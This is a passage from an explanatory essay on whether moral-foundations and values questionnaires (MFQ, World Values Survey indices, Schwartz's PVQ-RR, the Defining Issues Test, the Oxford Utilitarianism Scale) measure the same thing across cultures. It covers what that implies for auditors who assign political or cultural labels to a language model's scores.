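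Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 89 samples in which people had completed MFQ-1 and placed themselves on a political scale. These included 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org and 33,804 people from independent samples. The basic contrast held up, but the effects were larger among the YourMorals.org visitors, which Kivikangas and colleagues attribute partly to the visitors' interest in politics. The link also varied between regions and countries, with larger differences between left and right in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries they examined.

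In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, J. Matias Kivikangas writes that the review included no studies from China, India or any African country. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) covers much more of the world, with 96,851 people in 175 samples from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its average correlations are close to those that Kivikangas and colleagues found. Positive correlations again mean that conservatives, or people on the right, score higher.

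| Foundation | Average correlation | Range covering about 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −.15 | −.41 to .12 |
| Fairness | −.24 | −.51 to .06 |
| Loyalty | .28 | .00 to .52 |
| Authority | .39 | .08 to .63 |
| Purity | .36 | .06 to .61 |

The ranges are based on the variation between samples that Castilla-Estévez reports, excluding the variation expected by chance. Higher authority and purity scores go with right-wing politics almost everywhere, though sometimes only weakly. Higher care and fairness scores usually go with left-wing politics, but in some samples there is no link or it reverses.

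Even the average correlations are too weak to reveal much about an individual. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the more conservative of two people picked at random from a typical sample will have the higher authority score about 63% of the time, and the more liberal one will have the higher care score about 55% of the time.

Fairness scores separate left and right more sharply in individualistic countries, and purity scores separate them less in countries with traditional values. None of the 17 cultural measures that Castilla-Estévez tried explained why the links between politics and both care and loyalty vary. The questionnaire also made a difference for the three binding foundations, whose correlations with politics were about .12 to .20 higher in samples that used the 30-item MFQ-1 than in those that used its short form or another moral foundations scale. Castilla-Estévez treats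 this as a possible flaw in the scales, since the link between morals and politics should not depend much on the questionnaire. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that some of MFQ-1's fairness items are especially relevant to American politics, which may have inflated the correlations.

For some countries, the only evidence comes from YourMorals.org. A Moroccan who finds an American psychology website and completes a questionnaire in English may well have picked up American ideas of what liberals and conservatives believe. That would make the pattern look more universal than it is.

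Researchers also disagree on whether "left and right" can stand in for "liberal and conservative". Kivikangas reports that positions on the liberal–conservative scale are linked mainly to loyalty, authority and purity, and positions on the left–right scale mainly to care and fairness. Castilla-Estévez found no significant difference between the two sets of labels, but that analysis compared different samples, and countries that use different labels also differ in other ways. In Sweden, where people talk of left and right, the parties on either side disagree mostly about equality, and social conservatism varies more within each side than between them. Fairness and authority are the foundations most closely tied to politics there. Purity scores are low across the spectrum and have no link with the right once the other foundations are taken into account.

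### Race, religion and ideology within one country

The pattern also varies within the United States. A team led by the psychologists Don Davis and Kenneth Rice of Georgia State University found in 2016 that it did not replicate well among Black Americans, PsyPost reported. In two samples of Black and White participants, conservatism was more weakly related to the binding foundations among Black people than among White people. In the first sample, the weaker relationships were with authority and purity. The second sample had 490 people and measured conservatism with four questions instead of one.

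Metric invariance held in both samples, but scalar invariance did not. The researchers could therefore fairly compare how strongly each foundation was related to conservatism among Black and White Americans, but not the two groups' average scores. This makes it hard to dismiss the weaker link among Black Americans as a side effect of how the items work. A claim that Black Americans care more or less about purity than White Americans would not have the same support.

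Kivikangas and colleagues also found a difference between Black and White respondents. Kivikangas writes that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ in their foundation scores. One explanation is that people who follow politics closely learn which moral concerns belong to their side.

Religion makes purity scores especially hard to interpret. In 2017 Davis and four colleagues reported that the purity scale works differently for religious and non-religious people, and Castilla-Estévez notes this as one of the limits of MFQ-1. One purity item asks whether someone "acted in a way that God would approve of". An atheist with strict views on sex and self-control may rate this as irrelevant, while a believer with looser views may rate it highly. Atari and colleagues accept the criticism that the item served as a proxy for religious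 identity, and left God out of the revised questionnaire, MFQ-2. Purity scores on MFQ-2 still correlate at .72 with religiosity in a sample of mostly American participants, so a high score remains a better sign of religious commitment than of right-wing politics.

The most thorough test of invariance between left and right comes from Sweden. It used answers to the 30-item form from 2,282 adults who matched the population in age, sex and region. Forcing loadings and intercepts to be equal across seven groups, from the far left to the far right, hardly worsened the fit of the five-factor model. This is good evidence that Swedes on the left and right use the items in similar ways, but some of the models had an SRMR above the .08 cutoff, and the fit was worst for people furthest to the left.

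A subset of 607 people also answered items about liberty. When the researchers treated liberty as one construct, scalar invariance between left and right clearly failed, with CFI falling by about .03. It held when they split liberty into freedom from government and freedom to live as one likes. The single construct probably failed because the right prizes the first freedom and the left the second, so one liberty score means different things on each side. The same could happen with any broad concept if the two sides stress different parts of it, and fairness is an obvious candidate.

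### The revised questionnaire in 19 countries

MFQ-2 separates fairness into equality and proportionality. Atari and colleagues used it to survey 3,902 people in 19 countries, and predicted each person's conservatism from all six scores at once. Equality was the strongest predictor of being more left-wing (a coefficient of −.57), and authority was the strongest predictor of being more conservative (.55). Higher care scores also predicted lower conservatism (−.25), while higher proportionality (.30), loyalty (.24) and purity (.13) scores predicted greater conservatism.

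The MFQ-1 fairness score is ambiguous because equality and proportionality are related to political orientation in opposite directions. Among people who completed both questionnaires, MFQ-1 fairness correlated with equality at .33 and with proportionality at .20. A high score could therefore reflect a left-leaning wish to even out incomes or a right-leaning belief that hard workers should earn more. The relationship between equality and political orientation was also curved, with people at the two extremes scoring higher than those nearer the middle.

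These coefficients describe the 19 countries together. The statistical model let average conservatism vary by country but assumed that each foundation had the same slope in every country, so it cannot show whether respect for authority is as strongly associated with conservatism in Egypt as in Ireland.

Atari and colleagues tested in each country separately whether the foundations divide into individualizing and binding ones. They linked foundations whose scores rise together after accounting for all the others, then looked for clusters in the resulting network. In MFQ-1 data from 262,629 Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority and purity another. In 16 of the 19 countries, the six MFQ-2 scores formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had a division like the American one. In Peru, equality and purity formed one cluster and the other four foundations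 formed another.

With about 200 people per country, the method could have missed a weak division, but the clear American split is evidently not typical. Where all six scores form one cluster, people who score high on care also tend to score high on loyalty and authority. A profile that is high on care and low on the binding foundations, which American researchers would call liberal, may be unusual there and belong to no political camp.

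### Whether morals shape politics or politics shapes the answers

According to moral foundations theory, the foundations come before political identity. Graham and colleagues describe them as part of an evolved first draft of the mind, which makes some moral arguments more appealing to a child than others and so helps to produce liberal and conservative adults. The influence could also run the other way, if people absorb a political identity from family and friends and then answer moral questions as others on their side do.

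A correlation cannot show which of these accounts is right. Arceneaux et al. point out that the vast majority of the evidence for psychological roots of ideology comes from correlations between adults' self-reports in surveys taken at a single point in time.

Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, offer a better test. They let researchers check whether people's ideology predicts later changes in their moral scores, and vice versa. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith did this in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019) and concluded that ideology predicts moral foundations, contrary to the theory's assumption that the foundations come first.

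An earlier study by Smith, Hatemi and colleagues found that the moral foundations of Australian twins were neither heritable nor stable over time. On his website The Righteous Mind, Haidt replied that the researchers had improvised a very short measure for the first round, around 2008, and used a better one about two years later. People's scores could appear to change because the measure had improved, so in his view the study doesn't show whether their moral foundations were stable.

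Measurement error can also distort a panel study of whether moral foundations influence ideology or the reverse. A noisy measure predicts everything less well, so if foundation scores contain more error than answers about ideology, ideology will look like the stronger cause even when the two influence each other equally. This is a serious objection because MFQ-1 has low reliability. It weakens the evidence that ideology shapes moral foundations, but it is not evidence that the influence runs the other way.

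Voelkel and Brandt (2019), in *The effect of ideological identification on the endorsement of moral values*, found that the effect of being liberal or conservative on people's moral values depends on which group the question is about. For example, a conservative might score high when asked about loyalty to the army and low when asked about loyalty to a trade union. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a loyalty score measures a general disposition. The most plausible reading of the evidence so far is that political identity and moral values influence each other, so a foundation score partly reflects political identity.

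### What a partisan label can mean for a model

An auditor who calls a model liberal because of its MFQ-1 scores assumes a link between moral scores and political positions. In people, this link is modest and arises from upbringing, group loyalty and perhaps temperament. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people with different politics, so its answers about purity may not line up with its answers about taxes, and auditors need to check directly whether they do.

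A model's political label also depends on the country it is compared with. Suppose a model averages 3.8 on loyalty in MFQ-2. It would be more than half a standard deviation above the New Zealand average (3.22, SD 1.00), towards what counts there as the conservative side. The same score would be a full standard deviation below the Egyptian average (4.42, SD 0.62).

In many countries the main political divisions do not match the American ones. Castilla-Estévez describes politics in much of formerly communist Europe as a contest between nationalist and socialist positions on one side and liberal and globalist ones on the other. A model that scored high on both equality and loyalty could fit the first camp, although in the United States the equality score would suggest the left and the loyalty score the right. In the Philippines, people often divide over particular leaders more than over ideology,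 and in Taiwan relations with China are a central issue. An auditor checking whether a model favours one side in Taiwanese politics would learn more from asking it about China than from its authority score.

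## How other questionnaires given to models fare across cultures

MFQ-1 is one of many instruments that researchers use to describe a model's values. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, count fourteen that measure values or cultural orientation, and five of these put questions written for people directly to the model. Several draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Several others draw on the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel made from the World Values Survey. Didenko and colleagues turned the map's axes into scenarios for their own test. Other auditors have used the Defining Issues Test, which scores moral reasoning, or the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

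Other questionnaires given to models share MFQ-1's poor fit across cultures, some to a greater degree than others. Schwartz's questionnaires come closest to working the same way everywhere, but even their national averages cannot be compared exactly.

### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked people in about a hundred countries about religion, family, politics and work. Inglehart and Welzel condensed many of the answers into two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. Their map plots each country by its average scores, and an auditor can place a model on it by asking the model the same questions.

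Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that people's answers form a consistent orientation along either axis. Welzel had by then proposed two revised scores, one for secular values and one for emancipative values. These did somewhat better but seemed comparable only among a few rich post-industrial democracies.

The emancipative values index measures how much people want freedom from domination, for themselves and others. It has twelve items in four parts, and a country's score is a simple average.

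| Part | Answers that raise the score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Wanting children to learn independence and imagination, and not naming obedience |
| Choice | Finding divorce, abortion and homosexuality acceptable |
| Equality | Disagreeing that education matters more for boys, that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders |
| Voice | Giving priority to free speech, and to people having more say in government and in their jobs and communities |

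Averaging such different things makes a middling score hard to interpret. Rudnev points out in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that a score of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, could mean tolerance of homosexuality but little regard for children's independence, the reverse, or moderate views on both.

In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) notes that Alemán and Woods tested a shortened version of the index in only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and used a single country to represent each of three of those zones. Sokolov therefore tested all twelve items in all ten zones, using answers from 2010 to 2014. In several zones, the model reached no solution until Sokolov dropped some items. Sokolov dropped the item about men and scarce jobs in three zones that Welzel classes as Western, and the item about free speech in five zones. In every zone, at least one of the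 remaining items had a loading below .30, statistically indistinguishable from zero, or negative. The index therefore lacks even configural invariance, and the problem is not confined to poor or non-Western countries.

The method may explain part of this failure. The autonomy and voice items come from questions where people pick or rank priorities, so choosing one option leaves less room for another, and ordinary factor analysis handles such answers badly. But this doesn't explain why the equality items also failed, since people rate those by agreeing or disagreeing.

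Only the choice items had high loadings in every zone. They still failed the usual tests. With loadings forced to be equal across zones, CFI was .911, and with equal intercepts it was .557. (CFI was a perfect 1.000 at the configural level, but that means nothing. A model with one factor and three items has exactly as many quantities to estimate as the data supply, so it always fits.)

Sokolov then tried a more lenient test, approximate invariance. The usual test requires the differences between groups' loadings and intercepts to be exactly zero, while this one checks whether the data are compatible with small differences. For the ten zones, Sokolov set the limit so that about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. The choice items passed, but the result was somewhat fragile. One item has to set the scale of the factor, and when Sokolov used the homosexuality item for this,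 the test failed. The items passed again when the limit was widened to about 0.44.

The article concludes that choice is comparable across all the survey's countries, but not all the tests in its supplement support this. There Sokolov used the larger allowance and tested the countries in each of the survey's six waves. The first, second, third and fifth waves passed. The sixth gave mixed results, and the fourth failed until Sokolov removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The worst-fitting countries in the sixth wave were Bahrain, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine. In most of these countries, people's views on homosexuality were less closely related to their views on abortion and divorce than they are elsewhere. Sokolov suggests that this is because Sharia treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances.

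Differences in loadings and intercepts have a limited effect on how countries rank on choice. From the third wave on, raw national averages correlated at between .905 and .935 with averages corrected for these differences, except in the fourth wave, where the correlation was .817. The bias can also affect other findings. Countries that score higher on choice tend to have fewer people willing to fight for their country, and this correlation was −.50 with raw averages and −.44 with corrected ones.

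Welzel and Inglehart reply that such tests are the wrong standard for an index meant to describe whole societies. Even if they are right, the survey's three choice questions, on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, give an auditor the most reliable human baseline. If a model's answers to these questions match the Swedish public's, the auditor can call its answers Swedish on those three topics. Calling its values Swedish in general would require the other nine items, which are not related to one another in the same way across cultural zones.

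Other indices from the same survey vary just as much in how comparable they are across cultures. In *Comparability of Formative Measures*, Sokolov (2021) examined two that record what people think democracy means. The index of liberal notions of democracy reached partial metric invariance, but the index of authoritarian notions failed at the configural level.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people across situations, such as security, pleasure or the welfare of others. Earlier psychologists had mostly listed values, while Schwartz's theory adds the claim that values relate to one another in a circle, like the colours on a colour wheel. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, as when someone seeks both novelty and pleasure. Values on opposite sides conflict. Someone seeking excitement, for example, usually has to give up some safety.

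Researchers can cut the circle into as many slices as they need. The original theory had ten values, and a refined version has 19. Both fit into four broad groups that form two opposed pairs:

- Openness to change (independence and novelty) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition).
- Self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature) lies opposite self-enhancement (achievement and power).

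The latest questionnaire, the revised Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values, but never mentions values. Each item describes a person by what matters to them, such as being wealthy, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). For many purposes, researchers then centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's average rating across all items. Someone who rates tradition 5 and averages 5 overall gets a centred score of 0, while someone who rates it 4 and averages 3 gets +1. Centring corrects for a general habit of giving high ratings, a habit that inflates all five scores on MFQ-1.

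#### Evidence for the circle

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) analysed answers to 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. To test whether the values form the circle the theory predicts, they used multidimensional scaling, which draws a map that places values closer together the more positively they correlate in people's answers. When they pooled the groups with equal weight, all 19 values appeared around the map in the predicted order.

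They then drew a separate map for each group and rotated it to match the pooled one as closely as possible. On the map's first dimension, all 49 groups passed the usual threshold for similarity. On the second, 40 did, and only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed. Rotation somewhat favours agreement, but it cannot arrange the values in the expected circle if they are out of order on a group's own map.

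Other studies support the structure with different data. *Relations between higher order basic values*, which combined ten surveys spanning 104 countries and several questionnaires, found that openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-transcendence with self-enhancement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 for *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* and found that it measured the 19 values and the four broad groups consistently. This is much stronger support than the five moral foundations have received.

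#### Evidence about comparing averages

The circle reveals nothing about whether national averages are comparable. If the translation of the tradition items led every Ghanaian to rate them one point higher, Ghana's average on tradition would rise, but the correlations would stay the same and so would the map. To test the averages, Schwartz and Cieciuch needed factor models. They fitted a separate one to each of the four broad groups of values, and these are the CFI values across all 49 cultural groups:

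| Broad group | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |

Forcing the loadings to be equal barely worsened the fit for the first three. Schwartz and Cieciuch count all three as having metric invariance, although the drop for openness to change is .011, slightly over the usual limit. Self-enhancement failed at the configural level because its RMSEA was too high. Letting two pairs of similarly worded items share some error fixed this and brought the model close to metric invariance. The model fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and across all groups it fitted better in more developed countries (a correlation of .55 between CFI and the Human Development Index). Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate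 that people draw fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest where life is less secure.

Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered CFI by between .068 and .120, so none of the four models has scalar invariance. MFQ-1's CFI fell more at both steps in Iurino and Saucier's study, which compared only six countries. This comparison slightly favors Schwartz's questionnaire, because each of its models covers only a quarter of the circle, which is easier than fitting the whole circle at once, and because Schwartz and Cieciuch accepted a CFI of .90 where a stricter analyst would require .95. But its models were tested across 49 groups, which creates far more chances for misfit than six do.

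Without scalar invariance, researchers cannot use these data to tell whether the Japanese care more about conservation than Poles do, and Schwartz and Cieciuch write that it would be misleading to publish norms. Most of their samples were also convenience samples, and the average age was 20 in Vietnam and 45 in Britain.

They do think researchers can compare hierarchies, meaning the order in which each group ranks the values. This is reasonable when the gaps between values are wide, but too generous when two values are close, because a shift in one country's intercepts can reverse their order. The median centred score was 0.79 for caring about the people close to one and −1.40 for controlling others, and translation effects are unlikely to reverse a difference of more than two points on a six-point scale. But finding that a model also ranks kindness above dominance adds little to an audit,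 because nearly any human group would match it equally well.

Many studies use shorter versions, which separate the values less well. The European Social Survey includes a 21-item form meant to measure the ten original values. Cieciuch and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, recount that analysts could distinguish only seven of them, and that these seven had metric but not scalar invariance. A human baseline taken from that survey has both limits. Schwartz's questionnaires do better on the approximate test, as the choice items did. Sokolov reports that Cieciuch and colleagues used it to establish invariance for all 19 values with an earlier 57-item version.

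### The Defining Issues Test

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is older than the other instruments here and, unlike them, scores how people reason about moral problems. It is based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. In his theory, children first reason from reward and punishment, most people later reason from social rules, and some eventually reason from principles they can use to judge those rules.

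The current version, DIT-2, presents five dilemmas. In one, according to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, a doctor must decide whether to give a frail and suffering patient an overdose of painkillers. Respondents rate how important twelve considerations are to the decision, then rank the most important ones. Each consideration represents one of three schemas, or general ways of thinking: personal interest, maintaining norms, and postconventional reasoning, which appeals to moral ideals.

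The best-known result is the P score, the share of a respondent's ranking points that goes to postconventional considerations. In the standard scoring, the top four choices for each dilemma earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Someone who always ranks postconventional considerations first and third gets 6 of the 10 points, for a P score of 60.

This score applies the hierarchy. If one respondent thinks the most important question is whether the law allows the overdose, and another thinks it is whether the doctor would get into trouble, neither choice earns points towards P. A person who concludes after careful thought that shared rules should prevail over individual conscience will therefore look less developed than someone who prefers abstract principles. MFQ-1 would score the same person high on authority, without ranking that above or below anything else.

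The test's defenders have good evidence that the schemas and their order reflect real patterns in how people answer. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* cites a factor analysis of more than 44,000 people in which the items clustered around the three schemas. *Stages of moral judgment development*, a study of 55,319 completed tests, found that the order of the stages in the data fitted the theory well. But finding this order in a large pool of people does not establish that the items work the same way in each country, and a way of thinking is not better just because people tend to adopt it later.

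Schooling further complicates comparisons between countries. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* reports that education explains 30% to 50% of the variation in DIT scores, so a country's average will depend heavily on how many of the people tested went to university. The dilemmas are also closely tied to local settings. One concerns American students protesting against US foreign policy, and another a school board chair who must decide whether to hold a contentious public meeting. Respondents in a country without elected school boards have to imagine the institution before they can judge what its chair should do.

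Researchers who work with the DIT have noted that its evidence is largely Western. *Cultural dimensions and moral reasoning*, which compares students and graduates in Thailand and the United States, says that Kohlbergian research has taught psychologists much more about Western decision-making than about decision-making in Southeast Asia. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of measures of moral decision-making, found that the DIT was the most widely used measure and a candidate for the gold standard, with ample evidence of reliability. But the review warns that a test of moral development is poorly suited to finding differences among morally mature people, such as those between people who judge by consequences and people who judge by duties.

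The test's developers have answered some of this criticism by narrowing their claims. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) replaced Kohlberg's stages with schemas and redefined postconventional thinking. They also argued that theories like Kohlberg's are most useful for "macromorality", the laws, institutions and roles that organise a society, rather than for people's dealings with those they know. This sensible restriction removes much of what varies between cultures, such as duties to parents, from what the test claims to cover. However, researchers still rank the schemas and describe a move towards postconventional reasoning as progress to a higher one.

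A high P score is evidence that a model picks considerations worded in terms of rights and ideals. An auditor can call that model morally advanced, or more advanced than some nation's public, only by also accepting Kohlberg's ordering of moral stages as a standard for everyone.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Utilitarians hold that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. Kahane and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale on the idea that this view has two parts, and that ordinary people often accept one without the other. Five items measure impartial beneficence, for instance whether people should give a kidney to a stranger who needs one. Four measure instrumental harm, for instance whether it is right to harm an innocent person if that is necessary to help several others.

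Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and agreement always counts as more utilitarian. The scale therefore shares a weakness with MFQ-1, since anyone who tends to agree with statements will score as more utilitarian. A single total can also mislead, because someone who would give away a kidney but never harm an innocent person may get the same total as someone with the opposite views.

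Researchers used translations of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in many countries before anyone had checked them. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues used data from a large international project to check 15 translations, and produced a separate report on each, in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*. An auditor who gives a model the scale in several languages should consult the report for each language before treating the answers as equivalent.

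The most direct support for comparing countries comes from the Spanish version. Pascual-Soler and colleagues (2025), in *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, surveyed 1,047 people in Spain, 1,039 in Chile and 1,341 in Colombia. They found the two parts in all three countries, alongside a general factor that influences every item, and the scale passed their test of invariance. This was an easy test, however, because everyone read the same words in Spanish. It cannot reveal differences caused by translation, or differences between societies that differ more than Chile and Spain do.

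The table below sets these instruments beside MFQ-1. The levels are for exact invariance unless it says otherwise.

| Instrument | What it scores | Populations tested | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ-1, 20-item form | Five moral foundations | Students in 27 countries | None |
| Emancipative values index | Desire for freedom and equality | Ten cultural zones | None |
| Choice items of that index | Acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality | Ten cultural zones, and countries in six survey waves | Approximate scalar, with exceptions among Muslim-majority countries |
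| PVQ-RR | 19 values in a circle | 49 cultural groups | Metric for three of the four broad groups |
| PVQ, 21-item form | Ten values, of which seven are distinguishable | Countries in the European Social Survey | Metric for the seven |
| Defining Issues Test | Preference for postconventional considerations | Large pooled samples | Not established across countries |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm | Spain, Chile and Colombia | Invariance for the Spanish version only |

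## When scores can be compared across groups, and what that means for a model's score

National averages rarely pass the test for equal intercepts, so a strict rule of measurement invariance would stop researchers from comparing most countries and leave auditors with few human averages to compare with a model's. Some social scientists think the rule is wrong. Their arguments matter for audits because a good reason to relax the rule for two countries might also justify comparing a country with a model.

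### The case against requiring invariance

In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025), Bratt illustrates the mainstream view by quoting Leitgöb and colleagues, who write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Welzel, who created the emancipative values index, has opposed this view for a decade. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), he and Inglehart proposed that researchers judge an index mainly by its links with outside variables. *Against the Mainstream* (2023), by Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, defends a fuller version of this argument, which the three had published with Inglehart in 2021.

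Welzel and colleagues' central argument is that when a country's average on a survey question is close to the lowest or highest possible answer, people's answers have little room to vary, which limits how strongly they can correlate with answers to other questions. Suppose a survey asks whether abortion and divorce are acceptable, yes or no. In one country, half the people accept abortion and the same half accept divorce, so the answers correlate perfectly. In another, half accept abortion but 95% accept divorce. Even if everyone there who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation cannot exceed .23, because most people who reject abortion accept divorce too. A factor model based on these correlations will find different loadings in the two countries, even if people in both understand the questions the same way. The researchers conclude that a failed test cannot establish that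 people in different cultures read the items differently.

They also dispute the model behind the test. The usual factor model is reflective, which means it assumes the construct causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative model, the answers add up to the construct. Bratt gives the example of a survey about drinking, where the total amount of alcohol is meaningful whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. If emancipative values are a total of this kind, the measure is not flawed just because people who want independent children do not always support equality for women.

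On this view, an index is good if national scores relate to other things as theory predicts, for example if countries that score higher on choice have fewer people willing to fight for their country. In a reply published by Rudnev (2016) as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars who insist on internal coherence reject indices with strong links of this kind. Welzel and colleagues add that invariance tests use individuals' answers, while comparisons of countries use averages. They argue that most errors in individual answers are random and cancel out in a large sample.

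### What the defenders reply

Averaging removes only random error. If a translation leads everyone in a country to agree half a point more, surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of the inflated average. Bratt, who has some sympathy for the critics, makes the same objection.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer the argument from arithmetic with factor models designed for ordered categories. These models treat each answer as a range on an underlying continuous scale, so they can recover a strong connection between views on abortion and divorce in the second country as well as the first. Meuleman and colleagues also object that their opponents give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative, and do not discuss how doing so makes an instrument harder to validate.

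Their most important reply is that relying on links between scores and outside measures already assumes the scores are comparable. Suppose that people in four countries have the same regard for purity, 3.0 on average, but that translation adds 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the countries' scores. If religious attendance happens to rise in the same order, purity scores will rise with it solely because of the translations, and a researcher will take this as proof that the scale works. Such a coincidence is plausible because neighbouring countries often share both a religion and a family of languages. Sokolov simulated an example in which country-level bias strengthens correlations between national averages. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, also argue against relying on outside links, though they agree with Welzel and colleagues that factor models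 can mislead when the data violate the models' assumptions.

The argument from arithmetic is a weak defense of MFQ-1, because differences between national averages cannot explain why the five-factor model fits poorly within Sweden or within South Korea. MFQ-1's best link to an outside measure is that Authority scores correlate with right-wing politics almost everywhere. But each of these correlations compares people who read the same wording, so they do not show whether Turkey's average is comparable with Norway's.

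The practical harm from non-invariance depends on the scale. Bratt analysed answers to questions about trust in other people and in political institutions from 546,954 people in 39 countries, collected by the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2024. The items failed the test for equal intercepts across countries. Even so, in every round of the survey, simple national averages correlated at about .98 or higher with averages from alignment, a method that allows for differences in loadings and intercepts. Bratt warns that such a high correlation can hide one or two badly misplaced countries, and that simple averages make the results look more certain than they are. The trust items also fit their expected factors much better than the MFQ-1 items do, with a CFI of at least .99 in every round.

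Bratt concludes that passing a test of invariance does not guarantee comparable measurement either. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. People may give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer, so Bratt treated this as a known case in which scores were not comparable and checked whether the test would detect it. The test's limitation follows from the factor model. If every loading is 1 and something adds 0.6 to every item, the result looks exactly like a real difference of 0.6 in the construct. The test can detect only shifts that affect some items more than others.

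### Comparing cultures and selecting individuals

*The mismeasure of culture* (Kusano et al., 2025) argues that researchers have taken the invariance rule from a setting where it made sense to one where it seldom does. Invariance testing arose from concern about fairness when a test decides something important about an individual, as in hiring. If two applicants are equally able but the questions favour one applicant's group, that applicant may unfairly get the job. Researchers comparing cultures are looking for differences between groups, not choosing between individuals, so an item's working differently in two societies may be part of what they want to know.

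Kusano and colleagues use the example of the General System Justification Scale, which measures how far people see their society as fair and legitimate. Other researchers had criticised the scale for lacking invariance. Kusano and colleagues argue that its links with outside measures can still establish meaningful differences between countries. They also prefer plain non-invariance to the partial or approximate invariance that many researchers accept as a compromise. They ask researchers to decide beforehand what a scale is for and what is cultural about the thing it measures, and to separate differences that belong to the construct from those the method creates.

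*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on their paper, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparing scores, but doubts that correlations with outside measures can separate real differences from bias. It reports a simulation, designed to resemble the data Kusano and colleagues used, in which item intercepts shifted between countries. The shifts made the correlations between national scores and outside measures weaker and less stable. Bias in the same direction as the construct made the correlations too strong, while bias in the opposite direction hid real associations. The commentary adds that correcting total scores for differences in sample composition, such as age, does not fix items that work differently across groups.

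This is a strong objection, because a researcher with only the national scores and the outside measure cannot tell which of these cases applies. Links to outside measures are useful, but researchers also need to check the items. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* sensibly suggests treating a failed test as a reason to look for the cause and build it into the model. With purity, for instance, the cause may be the item about God's approval, which a researcher can replace before comparing atheists with believers.

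### One model and two populations

An example with invented numbers shows the consequences for an audit. Populations A and B answer the same purity questions in different languages, and the average underlying concern for purity is 3.0 in both. All loadings are 1. A's intercept is 0, so its mean score is 3.0. The wording in B's language raises the intercept to 0.6, so B's mean score is 3.6. A model scores 3.1.

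| How the auditor reads the model's score | Model's purity | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Not estimated | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| With A's intercept | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With B's intercept | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B hold the same view of purity, so the model is equally far from both under either intercept. An auditor who uses raw scores will still report that the model is much closer to A, entirely because of B's wording. If A is a Western country and B is not, the auditor may conclude that the model has a Western view of purity.

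With better human data, researchers could discover the 0.6 and subtract it from B's mean, and the auditor would then drop the mistaken claim about a Western view. The auditor still could not say whether the model values purity slightly more than both populations or clearly less.

In other cases the auditor's conclusion depends on which group's intercept is applied to the model. Suppose that people in B hold purity at only 2.6. The wording adds 0.6, so B's mean score is 3.2, and the model's score of 3.1 is 0.1 from each population's mean. Under A's intercept the model's purity is 3.1, which is 0.1 from A and 0.5 from B. Under B's intercept it is 2.5, which is 0.5 from A and 0.1 from B. Even with full knowledge of both populations, the auditor cannot tell which one the model resembles.

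### Which intercept applies to a model

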